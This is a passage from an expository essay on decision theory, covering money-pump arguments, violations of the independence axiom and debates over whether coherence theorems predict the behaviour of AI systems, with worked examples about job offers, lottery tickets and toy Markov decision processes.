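Gustafsson has since accepted that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best pumps against circular ones (Francis and Gustafsson 2025, *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*).

### Gaps and gambles

Their paper also shows how an agent with gaps can get into trouble with gambles. Translated into job offers, their main example is a choice between two ways of settling the matter by a coin toss:

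| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gamble | Oslo | Lisbon |
| Sweetened gamble | Lisbon with €1 | Oslo with €1 |

Whichever way the coin lands, the woman has no preference between the two gambles' outcomes. Some philosophers conclude that she may refuse the sweetened gamble, even though it gives her the same chances of the same cities plus a euro. Francis and Gustafsson argue that she has to prefer it, because any reasons to favor one city over the other cancel out between heads and tails, leaving only the extra euro.

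They also consider an agent that compares gambles one possible event at a time, ignores events where it has a gap, and prefers a gamble if it does better in some of the others and worse in none. Consider three gambles that depend on three equally likely events:

| | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Oslo with bonus | Lisbon | Plain Oslo |
| Gamble 2 | Plain Oslo | Oslo with bonus | Lisbon |
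| Gamble 3 | Lisbon | Plain Oslo | Oslo with bonus |

In the first event, the agent prefers the job from gamble 1 to the job from gamble 2, and in the other two events it has a preference gap between them. Gamble 2 beats gamble 3 in the same way, and gamble 3 beats gamble 1. The agent has gaps in its preferences between jobs, but its preferences between gambles form a cycle, so the pump that charges in advance will work on it.

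The rule for comparing gambles causes the problem. In Petersen's results for uncertain events, an agent with gaps is like a committee of expected-utility maximisers that share the same probabilities, and it prefers one gamble to another only if every member does. Every member gives the three gambles the same expected utility, because they offer the same three jobs with the same chances. Every member also prefers the sweetened gamble to the plain one. The agent's preferences therefore don't form a circle here, and it takes the extra euro while keeping its gap between Oslo and Lisbon.

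### What an observer would see

Wentworth objected that Petersen's results preserve nothing useful about the preference gap. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow picks one acceptable plan at the start, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. He argued that if we want to control a machine, what it does matters more than which other plans it would have found acceptable.

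If an agent runs once through offers it knows in advance, it chooses as some agent with complete preferences would, at least when its own preferences are transitive and the outcomes are certain. It ends with an outcome such that it prefers no other available outcome. We can always complete its preferences by ranking that final outcome above every outcome with which it has a preference gap, and this creates no cycle. An agent with the completed ranking would have made the same choices. One reader of Thornley's argument suggested something similar, in which the agent rolls a die before the game to choose a utility function and then follows it. Thornley replied that this roughly matches a known theorem.

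Petersen anticipated part of the objection in a passage written with Eric Chen. They imagine a mule that is hungry and thirsty and cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but that does not mean it preferred the hay all along. Bradley likewise denies that someone who always makes a choice must have complete preferences.

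This is a good answer to anyone who infers a preference from one choice, but Wentworth's complaint is about behaviour, and an agent with a preference gap behaves differently from an indifferent one only over many runs. Suppose a hundred copies of the woman each face the three offers, choosing at random where their preferences allow it, and half end up in Lisbon. If the recruiter doubles the Oslo bonus, about half may still end up in Lisbon. If they had been indifferent between Lisbon and Oslo with the smaller bonus, all hundred would now choose Oslo. This difference is useful to someone who runs many copies of a system or does not want small incentives to tip its choices, but not to someone who needs to know that one copy will not defend the plan it has already picked. Offers that the agent did not foresee also raise the question of whether its gaps erode over time.

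The claim that there are no coherence theorems sounds broader than Thornley's conclusion. He rejects the idea that a powerful agent without a utility function will probably acquire one later because it would otherwise lose out to money pumps. But he agrees that an agent with a single gap differs very little from an expected-utility maximiser, though one with many gaps may behave quite differently. He also accepts that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to a maximiser.

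## An agent that breaks the independence axiom and keeps to its plan

The woman with the job offers has no utility function because she has a preference gap. But an agent that ranks every pair of gambles without cycles may still not maximise expected utility. Its ranking must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which one it prefers.

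Suppose an investor prefers $1 million for certain to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If she doesn't win, she gets nothing. Both preferences are easy to understand. In the first choice, taking the certain million avoids any risk of getting nothing. In the second, she will probably get nothing either way, and lowering her chance of winning by one percentage point makes the prize five times larger.

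No expected-utility maximiser has both preferences. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference means the utility of $1 million is more than 10/11 of the utility of $5 million. Multiplying both sides by 0.11 shows that an 11% chance of $1 million has a higher expected utility than a 10% chance of $5 million, which contradicts the second preference.

The investor can still give every gamble a number. Suppose she values $1 million at 100, $5 million at 113 and getting nothing at 0. To score a gamble, she imagines playing it twice and averages the gamble's expected utility with the expected utility of the worse of the two outcomes.

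| Gamble | Expected utility | Worse of two plays | Her number |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m for certain | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10/11 chance of $5m | 102.7 | 93.4 | 98.1 |
| 11% chance of $1m | 11 | 1.21 | 6.105 |
| 10% chance of $5m | 11.3 | 1.13 | 6.215 |

These numbers are a utility function over gambles. Her preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and continuity, and break only independence. Several theories of choice have this feature. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that defends agents like the investor, Thornley points out that some of these theories only describe how people choose, although the philosopher Lara Buchak defends one as an account of rational choice.

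### Two tickets and two fees

A dealer will draw one of a hundred numbered balls. The investor holds a ticket that pays $1 million if the number is 11 or lower. For $100, the dealer offers to exchange it for a ticket that pays $5 million if the number is 10 or lower. She prefers the new ticket, so she pays.

The dealer draws a ball and announces only whether the number is 11 or lower. If it is, her ticket has a 10/11 chance of paying $5 million, and her old one would pay $1 million for certain. The dealer then offers to swap the tickets back for another $100, and she accepts.

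| | Number above 11 | Number 11 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| She refuses both exchanges | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| She makes both exchanges | −$100 | $999,800 |

She is worse off in both cases than if she had done nothing. Whether this happens to her, even if she knows about both offers in advance, depends on how she plans:

- **A naive chooser** buys the $5 million ticket and intends to hold it, but changes her mind after the announcement and pays twice.
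- **A sophisticated chooser** foresees that she would exchange the tickets back, so she declines the first offer. She loses nothing, but she is left with the ticket she likes less.
- **A resolute chooser** pays $100 for the $5 million ticket and keeps to her plan by refusing to exchange it back. McClennen developed resolute choice as a doctrine in a book published in 1990.

Gustafsson describes a pump that works on the sophisticated chooser. She starts with the $5 million ticket and can pay the dealer $100 now to go away. If she doesn't pay and the number is 11 or lower, he will offer to swap her ticket for the $1 million ticket at no charge. She knows that she would accept the swap, so refusing to pay amounts to holding the $1 million ticket. She prefers the $5 million ticket, even after paying $100 for it, so she pays. Yet she could have kept it for free by refusing both offers, as a resolute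 chooser would.

*On The Independence Axiom* at first described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps. Thornley corrected this, and the essay now includes a note that only resolute choosers are immune.

Gustafsson's pump requires an agent whose preference reverses. An agent also breaks independence if she prefers the certain million to the 10/11 chance but is indifferent between the two tickets before the draw. Gustafsson handles this case by reducing the million so slightly that she still prefers it to the 10/11 chance. A ticket for the reduced million is worse than the original $1 million ticket, which she ranks equal to the $5 million ticket, so by transitivity it is also worse than the $5 million ticket. Her preference now reverses, and the pump works.

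### Allais's choices and a coin

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In the version with dollars, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. The investor would too, because her number is 99.2 for the first gamble and 100 for the certain million.

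Gustafsson notes that an agent can make these two choices without having a preference between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. He therefore needs another pump, in which a coin toss decides which gamble the agent holds and what the dealer offers for it.

| | Chance of $5m | Chance of $1m | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads: she holds | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| Heads: he offers | 10% | 0 | 90% |
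| Tails: she holds | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Tails: he offers | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Suppose that each exchange costs $2. She would accept the offer whether the coin lands heads or tails. But before the toss, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, whether she would accept both offers or refuse both. Accepting both would therefore cost her $2 without changing her chances. If she foresees that she will accept, she will pay the dealer $1 before the toss to withdraw the offers, although she could have refused them for free.

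### Ignoring what might have happened

Like the pumps against circular preferences, these assume that only the options still ahead matter. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability, after the branching diagrams that represent choices and chance events. Agents can satisfy the assumption and still remember everything, as long as branches that are no longer available don't affect their choices. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* incorrectly takes it to mean that agents have no memory.

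Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence from two requirements. The first is that the consequences an agent chooses do not depend on the structure of the decision tree. The second is that the agent behaves consistently in subtrees, treating what remains of a problem as it would treat the same problem on its own.

The tickets illustrate the derivation. Suppose that in one situation the investor must choose a ticket before the draw. In another, she chooses only after hearing that the number is 11 or lower, and gets nothing if it is higher. Both situations offer the same chances of the same prizes, so she must choose the same ticket in each to meet the first requirement. To meet the second, once she hears the announcement she must choose as if her only options from the start had been a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She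 would take the million, so she must also choose the $1 million ticket before the draw, as independence requires. Hammond shows that if behaviour is also continuous, it must maximise expected utility.

A sophisticated investor breaks the first requirement, because she takes the $5 million ticket before the draw and the $1 million ticket after it. A resolute investor breaks the second, and so does the woman with the job offers, who refuses the Oslo job without a bonus because she once turned it down with one.

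Hammond's paper opens by calling it an almost unquestioned hypothesis that acts are valued by their consequences (quoted in Levi 2012, *Consequentialism and sequential choice*). The resolute investor can accept this hypothesis, because she values each plan by the chances it gives her of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. She denies only that she should value the rest of a plan separately once part of the uncertainty has been resolved.

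The sure-thing principle, a related axiom, shows what this denial involves. It requires that when two acts have the same results outside some event, a preference between them does not depend on what those shared results are. Siniscalchi (2026), in *Foundations for Structural Preferences*, notes that independence implies this principle, and uses the principle to define what an agent prefers after an event. We give both acts the same results, whichever we like, in the cases that did not happen, and ask which act the agent prefers beforehand.

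The investor's plan depends on what numbers above 11 pay. If they pay nothing, she plans to hold the chance of $5 million. If they pay $1 million, the choice before the draw becomes Allais's first one, and she plans to hold the certain million. A resolute investor could therefore hear the same announcement twice, face the same two tickets, and choose differently because of what a higher number would have paid. An observer who didn't know what the higher numbers paid would think her preferences had changed.

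The economist Mark Machina objected in 1989 that disregarding the lost branches assumes what such an agent denies. In one of his examples, a mother has a single treat for her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright. This breaks independence, which requires her to be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the treat to either child. Once the coin favours Abigail, the mother wants Abigail to have the treat. If she considered only what was still possible, she would want to toss again after every toss and would never hand it over.

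Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. The mother's preferences then do not break independence. This seems right about the mother, but it does not show that someone who cares only about money must ignore the lost branches.

Another argument for independence needs no dealer. *On The Independence Axiom* takes it from a 2012 post by Benja Fallenstein. If one piece of news would make an action more attractive than another, and the opposite news would make it no less attractive than the other, it should already be more attractive before the news. The investor violates this principle. News that the number is 11 or lower would make her prefer the $1 million ticket, and news that it is higher would leave her indifferent between two worthless tickets. Yet before the news she prefers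 the $5 million ticket.

Fallenstein imagines a perfect reasoner that compares complete plans for every possible situation. The essay objects that real agents live in time and cannot survey all histories at once. This objection is weak for a defender of resolute choice, because a resolute chooser also compares complete plans. A better answer is that the argument assumes a plan's value is built up from how attractive its parts look after each piece of news, and the investor does not accept that assumption.

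### When the odds are unknown

Agents can also break the standard axioms because they dislike unknown odds. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example uses two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and nobody knows the proportion in the second. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on the first urn, whether the bet is on red or on black.

*On The Independence Axiom* defends this preference for gamblers whose winnings compound. It gives the growth rate of a gambler's wealth as p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f), where p is the chance of winning and f is the fraction of wealth staked. This expression is linear in p, so for a fixed stake, average growth depends only on the mean of p. The essay mistakenly calls the expression concave in p, which would mean that uncertainty about p lowers average growth. Knowing the odds would help a gambler choose the stake, as the essay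 also argues, but Ellsberg's bets have fixed prizes, so there is no stake to adjust.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) offer a simple pump against such preferences. They assume that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and that once she learns something, she compares bets only by what they pay in the cases that remain possible. For example, if she learns that the winning number in a lottery was 5 or 18, she disregards what her tickets would have paid for other numbers.

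Suppose she learns whether the balls drawn from the two urns have the same colour. If they do, a bet on red from the first urn wins exactly when a bet on red from the second wins, so she is indifferent between them. The same is true of the two bets on black. If the colours differ, there are two possibilities:

- She may like red from the second urn at least as much as red from the first. In that case, whatever she learns about the colours, she no longer prefers the first urn for a bet on red.
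- She may still prefer red from the first urn. But that bet now wins exactly when black from the second urn does, and red from the second urn wins exactly when black from the first does. She must therefore prefer black from the second urn to black from the first. Whatever she learns, she no longer prefers the first urn for a bet on black.

So for at least one colour, she knows that her preference for the first urn will disappear whatever she hears. Suppose that colour is red, and she holds a red ticket for the first urn that carries a $1 charge. The dealer will tell her whether the colours match and then offer to swap her ticket for a red ticket for the second urn with no charge, unless she pays him $1 now to go away. She foresees that she will accept the swap whatever he tells her. If she dislikes unknown odds enough, she would rather have the first ticket at a total cost of $2 than the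 second for nothing, so she pays $1 to avoid free information and an offer she could have refused.

Earlier arguments against ambiguity aversion often relied on a strong form of backward induction. Elga and Gustafsson need only a weaker form, which is also enough for the pump in which the agent pays in advance. They also give a version for naive choosers. A resolute chooser escapes by planning to keep the first ticket and then refusing the exchange, even though she will then have no reason other than the plan to prefer the ticket she holds.

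### The case against keeping to the plan

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways of being resolute and rejects all of them as answers to money-pump arguments. Suppose the investor holds the $5 million ticket and hears that the number is 11 or lower. She now prefers the certain million, so if she keeps the ticket, she chooses against her own preference. She had reason to choose the plan when it gave her better overall chances than any other, but that reason no longer applies once the numbers above 11 are ruled out.

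She might instead have changed her preferences when she adopted the plan, so that she now wants to keep the ticket. Gustafsson regards this as a success for the money-pump argument, since the agent had to abandon her original preferences to avoid being exploited. He adds that the dealer's scheme did not include the option of changing her preferences or binding herself to the plan. If that option cost enough, she would reject it and face the original problem again.

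These are serious objections to resoluteness as a requirement of rationality. But changing her later preferences does not make the investor an expected-utility maximiser. Her new preferences still depend on the payoff in the branch that did not occur, since she would want the $5 million ticket if higher numbers had paid nothing and the certain million if they had paid $1 million. And a program that calculates a complete plan at the start and then executes it may not need a costly device to keep it to that plan.

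A resolute investor who knows the offers in advance also avoids dominated strategies by her own standards. Her formula gives one plan a higher number than another if it does at least as well in every case and better in some case that may occur, so the plan with the highest number is never dominated. She therefore cannot be pumped and misses no sure gain. Her utility function ranks whole plans.

Her plan does not cover an offer she did not foresee. If she starts afresh after the announcement, the dealer can sell her the $1 million ticket and complete the pump. To be safe, she has to ask what she would have planned if she had known about the offer. People who work on decision theory for AI call this reasoning updateless, because the agent still cares about possibilities that its observations have ruled out. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog essay on Gustafsson's book, rejects Decision-Tree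 Separability for this reason. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant went further in a 2022 comment quoted in *On The Independence Axiom*. He wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that agents stop caring about such possibilities, and he considers the whole idea of maximising expected utility a mistake.

In 2001 the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and added a requirement they called maximal opportunism, which belongs to the same family as the sure-gain condition. They proved that behaviour can meet both requirements while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Maximal opportunism and two further conditions together imply that there is a choice function that obeys the sure-thing principle and always selects the highest option in some complete and transitive ranking. Avoiding pumps and taking gains therefore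 cannot establish those two conditions, and anyone who wants the standard theory must argue for them separately.

*On The Independence Axiom* discusses an argument for expected utility that doesn't use a money pump. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2009 that an agent facing many independent gambles of limited size should increasingly judge them by their averages. The investor's formula shows why. Suppose her utility is money, and someone offers her a coin toss that wins $3 or loses $2. The expected gain is 50 cents, but the worse of two plays averages a loss of 75 cents, so her number is −0.125 and she refuses. If she considers a hundred such tosses together, the expected gain is $50 and her number is about 43, so she accepts them all.

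The essay objects that gains often multiply instead of adding up, as when an investor keeps staking a share of her wealth. But an investor who maximises the growth rate of such wealth is maximising its expected logarithm, which is an expected utility. Armstrong's argument has the narrower limit that it does not apply to a single large gamble, such as one chance at $5 million.

### A couple who want to be fair

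Garrabrant gives an example of a reasonable preference that breaks independence. A married couple is choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. His preference is stronger, so if those are the only options, they will choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that he will get a job in California, and he would like California much better than either city. She likes California about as much as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he does not, because he already gets his first choice in the more likely case.

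One rule that leads to this agreement is to multiply the spouses' expected utilities and choose the plan with the highest product. Suppose Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 2, 5 and 10 to him, and 4, 2 and 2 to her.

| Plan | His expected utility | Her expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Boston | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 8.4 | 2.4 | 20.16 |
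| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 9 | 2 | 18 |

Mixing both cities with the same chance of California has reversed the couple's preference. A dealer might wait until the job falls through and then offer to move them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse. They chose Atlanta for this case because the husband had a good chance of California, and losing that chance does not make the agreement unfair.

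One reader replied that the couple could do better with insurance. They could move to Boston if the job fell through, and the husband could compensate his wife. Garrabrant said he had deliberately chosen a decision so large that compensation might not be possible. He agreed that if compensation is possible at a fixed rate, the couple should maximise the sum of their utilities at that rate and settle the difference with a payment.

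Another reader proposed adding the job offer to the description of each outcome. Moving to Atlanta after losing a chance at California would then be a different outcome from moving there when California was never possible, and the couple could maximise expected utility over these fuller outcomes. This repair works for any violation of independence, just as finer descriptions can remove any circle of preferences. *On The Independence Axiom* therefore criticises the version economists apply in practice, in which outcomes are things like money, goods and years of life.

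## A policy that never moves, and what a utility function is about

The couple's move to Atlanta fits expected utility once each outcome records whether California had been possible. We can extend this repair until each outcome is a complete history of the world. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that every possible behaviour then maximises some utility function. We therefore can't predict anything about what a system will do just from knowing that it has a utility function.

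His construction starts from a policy, a rule that gives the system's action after every possible history. The system scores one point whenever it follows the policy and none otherwise. Following the policy earns a point at every step, and any other policy earns less. The construction needs a small change if the system can end its own run. Suppose a robot's policy is to press its off switch at the third step, for a total of three points. If the robot didn't press the switch, it would lose one point but could collect 97 more over the next 97 steps. Awarding no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

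AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behaviour. Whatever an agent did, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. If a random number generator drives its motors, the robot has no goal in any ordinary sense and nobody can exploit it, yet some utility function over histories gives its exact sequence of twitches the highest number. If it breaks down halfway, another function gives the highest number to histories in which it breaks at that moment. A robot that tried to twitch as often as possible, by contrast, would have a reason to prevent breakdowns and perhaps to gather resources. Omohundro's argument that AI systems will protect themselves and acquire resources applies to the second robot but not to the random one, although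 both maximise a utility function.

Shah makes a similar reply to the worry that a powerful maximiser with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose the function is meant to give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but its designer mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. The worst result of maximising this slightly wrong function is a stubbed toe.

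He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. But that is a fact about the people who build machines, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about preferences.

A utility function is informative when it is shorter than the list of choices it summarises. Ten options make 45 pairs, and a ranking of the ten determines the choice in every pair. A robot that can twitch left or right at each of twenty steps has 1,048,576 possible histories, and only one will happen. A utility function that singles out that history adds nothing to the record of the twitches, and nobody could have written it down before they happened.

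### What counts as going round in a circle

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, took up Shah's objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He was responding to Yudkowsky's prediction that people will not be able to spot violations of coherence in a sufficiently optimised agent. The axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concern an agent's preferences at one moment, over hypothetical gambles with mutually exclusive outcomes. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what people will see an agent do over time, so it needs a definition of coherence that the theorem does not provide.

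Ngo considers agents with preferences over states, which are snapshots of the world at an instant, and agents with preferences over trajectories, which are complete histories. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she has preferences over states and could have stayed where she was, she has paid $150 to end up where she started. But if she has preferences over trajectories, she may have wanted the round trip itself.

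Shah's construction makes every sequence of choices coherent if the utility function is defined over trajectories. But defining it over states excludes some sensible goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. There may be no snapshot of the world that contains enough information to tell whether she succeeded, because the records of earlier readers could have been lost or forged. He also uses Shah's example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

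Another difficulty with states is that the traveller never returns to quite the same one. When she gets back to San Francisco, she is older and remembers the journey. People usually ignore such differences. For example, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later looks inconsistent, even though he now has both an ice cream and the memory of refusing one. But no coherence theorem requires a machine to ignore that memory.

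Ngo later added that an agent indifferent between all states may do anything at all, so even preferences over states exclude no behaviour unless we also exclude that much indifference. He concluded that people should give up formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and talk about goal-directedness instead, which is openly a matter of judgement. (A note on the original essay says that he no longer trusts its two definitions but stands by its broad thrust.)

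He is right that the mathematics does not choose the outcomes, so an observer has to use judgement to choose them. But if the observer chooses them before watching the machine, the machine can fail the test, and no further judgement is needed to tell whether it has. For example, if we decide in advance to record only the traveller's city and her bank balance, three trips round the bay will count against the claim that she wants to be in San Francisco with as much money as possible.

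### A theorem about final states

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) make such a choice in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. In reply to Shah's objection, they argue that coherence concerns whether a system maximises utility "over some specific stuff", which in their theorem is the state of the world at one final time.

The setting is a deterministic Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. At each step, the current state and the system's action determine the next state. The policy may depend only on the time and the current state. Only the final state has a value. If all final states have the same value, which the essay calls uniform values, then every policy is optimal.

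The theorem says that some policies are optimal for no final values except uniform ones, and it identifies those policies. The proof works backwards in time. Write v(s) for the value of ending in state s, T for the final time, and V(s, t) for the best final value that the system can still reach from state s at time t. Then:

- V(s, T) = v(s).
- V(s, t) is the largest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the system can move to from s.

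A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the largest V. Such a policy, started from any state s at any time t, ends in a final state worth V(s, t).

Now suppose that at some time the system could move to either J or K from each of two different states, and that it moves to J from one and to K from the other. If the policy is optimal, the first move implies that J is worth at least as much as K, and the second that K is worth at least as much as J, so they are worth the same. The policy leads from J to some final state a, and from K to some final state b. Since it is optimal, J is worth v(a) and K is worth v(b), so v(a) = v(b).

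Longer loops have the same effect. Say that a policy picks a over b if, from some state at some time, it ends in a when it could have ended in b. An optimal policy picks a over b only if v(a) is at least v(b). If it picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, all three must have the same value. If loops of this kind connect all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if v gives every final state the same value.

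If they don't, some other values fit. Final states connected by a loop go in the same group. No loops run between groups, so the sorting procedure that numbered the coffee drinker's options can number the groups from worst to best. Whenever the policy picks a over b, a's number is at least as high as b's, so the policy is optimal for these numbers. There are at least two groups, so the numbers are not uniform.

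### Three states

Let there be three states, each of which can lead to every other or to itself, and let one move remain.

| Policy | From A it ends in | From B | From C | Final values it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays put | A | B | C | Only A = B = C |
| Goes to A | A | A | A | A at least as high as B and C |
| Leaves C for A, otherwise stays put | A | B | A | A = B, with C no higher |
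| Moves from A to B, B to C, C to A | B | C | A | Only A = B = C |

A policy that never moves stays in A when it could have moved to B or C, so A must be a best state. It also stays in B or C if it starts there, so those must be best states too, and the only utility functions that fit assign all three states the same value. Giving the system more moves would not change this, because it would not use them.

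The policy in the last row moves in a cycle, so if each move costs a cent, a dealer can collect three cents and leave the system where it began. A system that stays put never pays anyone, so it can't be money-pumped. Yet both policies fail the theorem's condition, which is therefore stronger than being unexploitable.

The additional requirement concerns missed gains. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, a system that starts in B and stays there misses a free gain of 1. For every other set of unequal values, there is also some starting state from which staying put misses a gain. So the theorem includes a version of the sure-gain condition. But the system misses something by its own standards only if it has such values. A system that cares about none of the three states loses nothing by staying put, and under the theorem it is indifferent between everything, which is how Thornley described Yudkowsky's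 rock.

Whether even that description fits depends on how we treat ties. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a related essay, considers a rule that a system must choose at random between equally good options. A system that always stays put breaks this rule, so no values fit it, not even uniform ones. The essay's example is a system that trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If ties require a random choice, each trade means that the new food has a higher value than the old one, and no values can satisfy all three trades. If the system may break ties as it likes, the three foods must have equal value, but other things in the world can still differ in value.

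The theorem does not reliably detect preference gaps. Let C be plain Oslo, A be Oslo with the bonus, and B be Lisbon. The woman with the job offers swaps plain Oslo for Oslo with the bonus whenever she can do so directly, and otherwise keeps what she has. This is the policy in the third row, and it fits a utility function that gives Lisbon and the better Oslo job the same number. If her preferences stay the same but she can get from plain Oslo to the bonus only by way of Lisbon, she stays put everywhere, and with two moves left the only utility functions that fit give all three options the same number.

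### Checking a system without knowing its goal

The backward calculation can also test a system that estimates how good each position is and always moves to the one with the highest estimate. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* introduces the idea with a stored table of Fibonacci numbers, in which each entry should be the sum of the previous two. If three neighbouring entries are 3, 5 and 11, the table contains an error, whatever its other entries are.

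The essay then describes a game played with a whole number from 0 to 99. On each of ten turns, the player applies one of four operations:

- Double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone.
- Add 2.
- Subtract 1.
- Halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing, and only the final number earns points. From 23, the player can reach 23, 25, 22 or 70 in one turn. The value of holding 23 with five turns left therefore equals the highest value among those four numbers with four turns left. This is a Bellman equation, the standard consistency condition in dynamic programming, and it holds whatever the final numbers are worth. If a player's estimates violate it, at least one of them is wrong, however points are assigned to final numbers.

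*Coherence of Caches and Agents* suggests that people's estimates go wrong in this way. Someone may hear repeatedly that spreading a certain message is important and come to value spreading it, even though this serves nothing she ultimately wants.

### Points along the way

The theorem needs the restriction to final states. Suppose the system that stays put has two moves, the final values are 3 for A and 0 for B and C, and each step spent staying in place earns 4 more points. From B, staying twice earns 8. Moving to A and then staying earns 4 + 3 = 7, as does staying and then moving to A. Staying put is now optimal, even though the final values are far from uniform. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* observes that this works for any policy, because we can always reward whatever the system does by enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

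In this example, the points have to be for the act of staying. Points for being in a particular state at a particular time would not help, because the system can get from any state to any other. If being in A at noon earned more points than being in B at noon, a system in B just before noon should move to A.

A reply to a reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives a general recipe for producing any pattern of values with immediate rewards. Begin at the last step and work backwards. At each step, set the reward to the value the position should have, minus the best total available afterwards. If a position should be worth 10 and the best continuation is worth 7, its reward is 3. (The formula in the reply has this subtraction the wrong way round.)

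Wentworth and Lorell compare final values to electric charges. Charges placed everywhere can produce any electric field, so no field can be ruled out on its own. But in a vacuum, away from the charges, the field has to satisfy strict equations. Similarly, a system's behaviour has to meet strict conditions only when it acts for the sake of something far in the future. If incoherent behaviour maximises anything, it must be mostly short-range objectives.

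This answers Shah's objection about what coherence theorems can imply, but it does not explain why an AI system should care only about the distant future. One reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* objected that a long-term goal and a rock are not the only options. Bob wants to be out of debt eventually, but he also wants to act with honour the whole time. If he could clear his debt tomorrow by cheating a friend and instead pays it off over two years, he may fail a test based only on his final bank balance. His planning is sound, but the test does not measure whether he acted with honour.

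Shah and Wentworth disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Shah knew his objection was misleading by itself and used it to make a different point. Shah accepts that an agent which cares about outcomes in the world, and pursues them competently, will have many of the properties that worry people. He wants an argument that a system will care about outcomes in the first place, which the theorem assumes. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that there is still a pressure toward goals.

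### Loss of what?

The choice of what utility is about also affects what counts as a money pump, because a pump has to leave the system with less by some measure. Suppose that states differ only in how many coins the system has, and that at each step it can keep its coins or give one away. If it always gives one away, it ends with the fewest coins it could have had from any starting state, so its policy is optimal for values that rise as the number of coins falls. This policy is coherent by the theorem's standard, even though a dealer could take every coin the system owns.

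We would call that exploitation only if we assumed the system wanted the coins. The theorem is therefore stricter than a test for money pumps when a system stays put, and more lenient when a system steadily gives away something we expected it to value. Omohundro's driver, who circles the bay until the petrol runs out, wastes petrol if he wants to get somewhere, but not if he enjoys the drive.

One participant in the debate over Shah's objection imagined a school class playing a pretend stock market. The pupils want the prices to match their favourite numbers, such as 69 and 666, and don't care about finishing with a lot of pretend money. Anyone who did care about the money could easily profit from them, but the pupils would lose nothing they wanted. Another participant replied that the pupils would soon run out of money and that more careful traders would then set the prices. That is a good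 argument about which traders last in a market, but it doesn't show that the pupils were failing at what they were trying to do.

Omohundro's choice of physical resources as the measure of loss makes sense because they help with very many goals. If a machine burns fuel for no visible benefit, it is usually reasonable to suspect a mistake. But this is a presumption about what machines want, and it is weakest for the systems Shah described, which may want nothing. When people know what a system is for, they can measure loss more directly. The administrator Robert aimed only to save lives, so his inconsistent prices per life counted against him, whatever he felt about money.

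The choice of outcomes can also change whether a system looks consistent, even when nobody disputes that the system is pursuing something. Alice and Bob's market looked inconsistent when the outcomes were the total numbers of peppers and mushrooms, but it had only preference gaps when the outcomes specified who held what. A claim that a system has or lacks a utility function is therefore incomplete until it specifies the outcomes being compared.

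### Nearly optimal systems, beliefs and memory

Real systems are at best nearly optimal, and *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* extends easily to them. Suppose a policy always ends within a small amount e of the best final value it could have reached. If it picks a over b, then v(a) is at least v(b) − e. If it also picks b over a, the two values differ by at most e. In the three-state example, staying put is therefore nearly optimal only if the three states are nearly equal in value.

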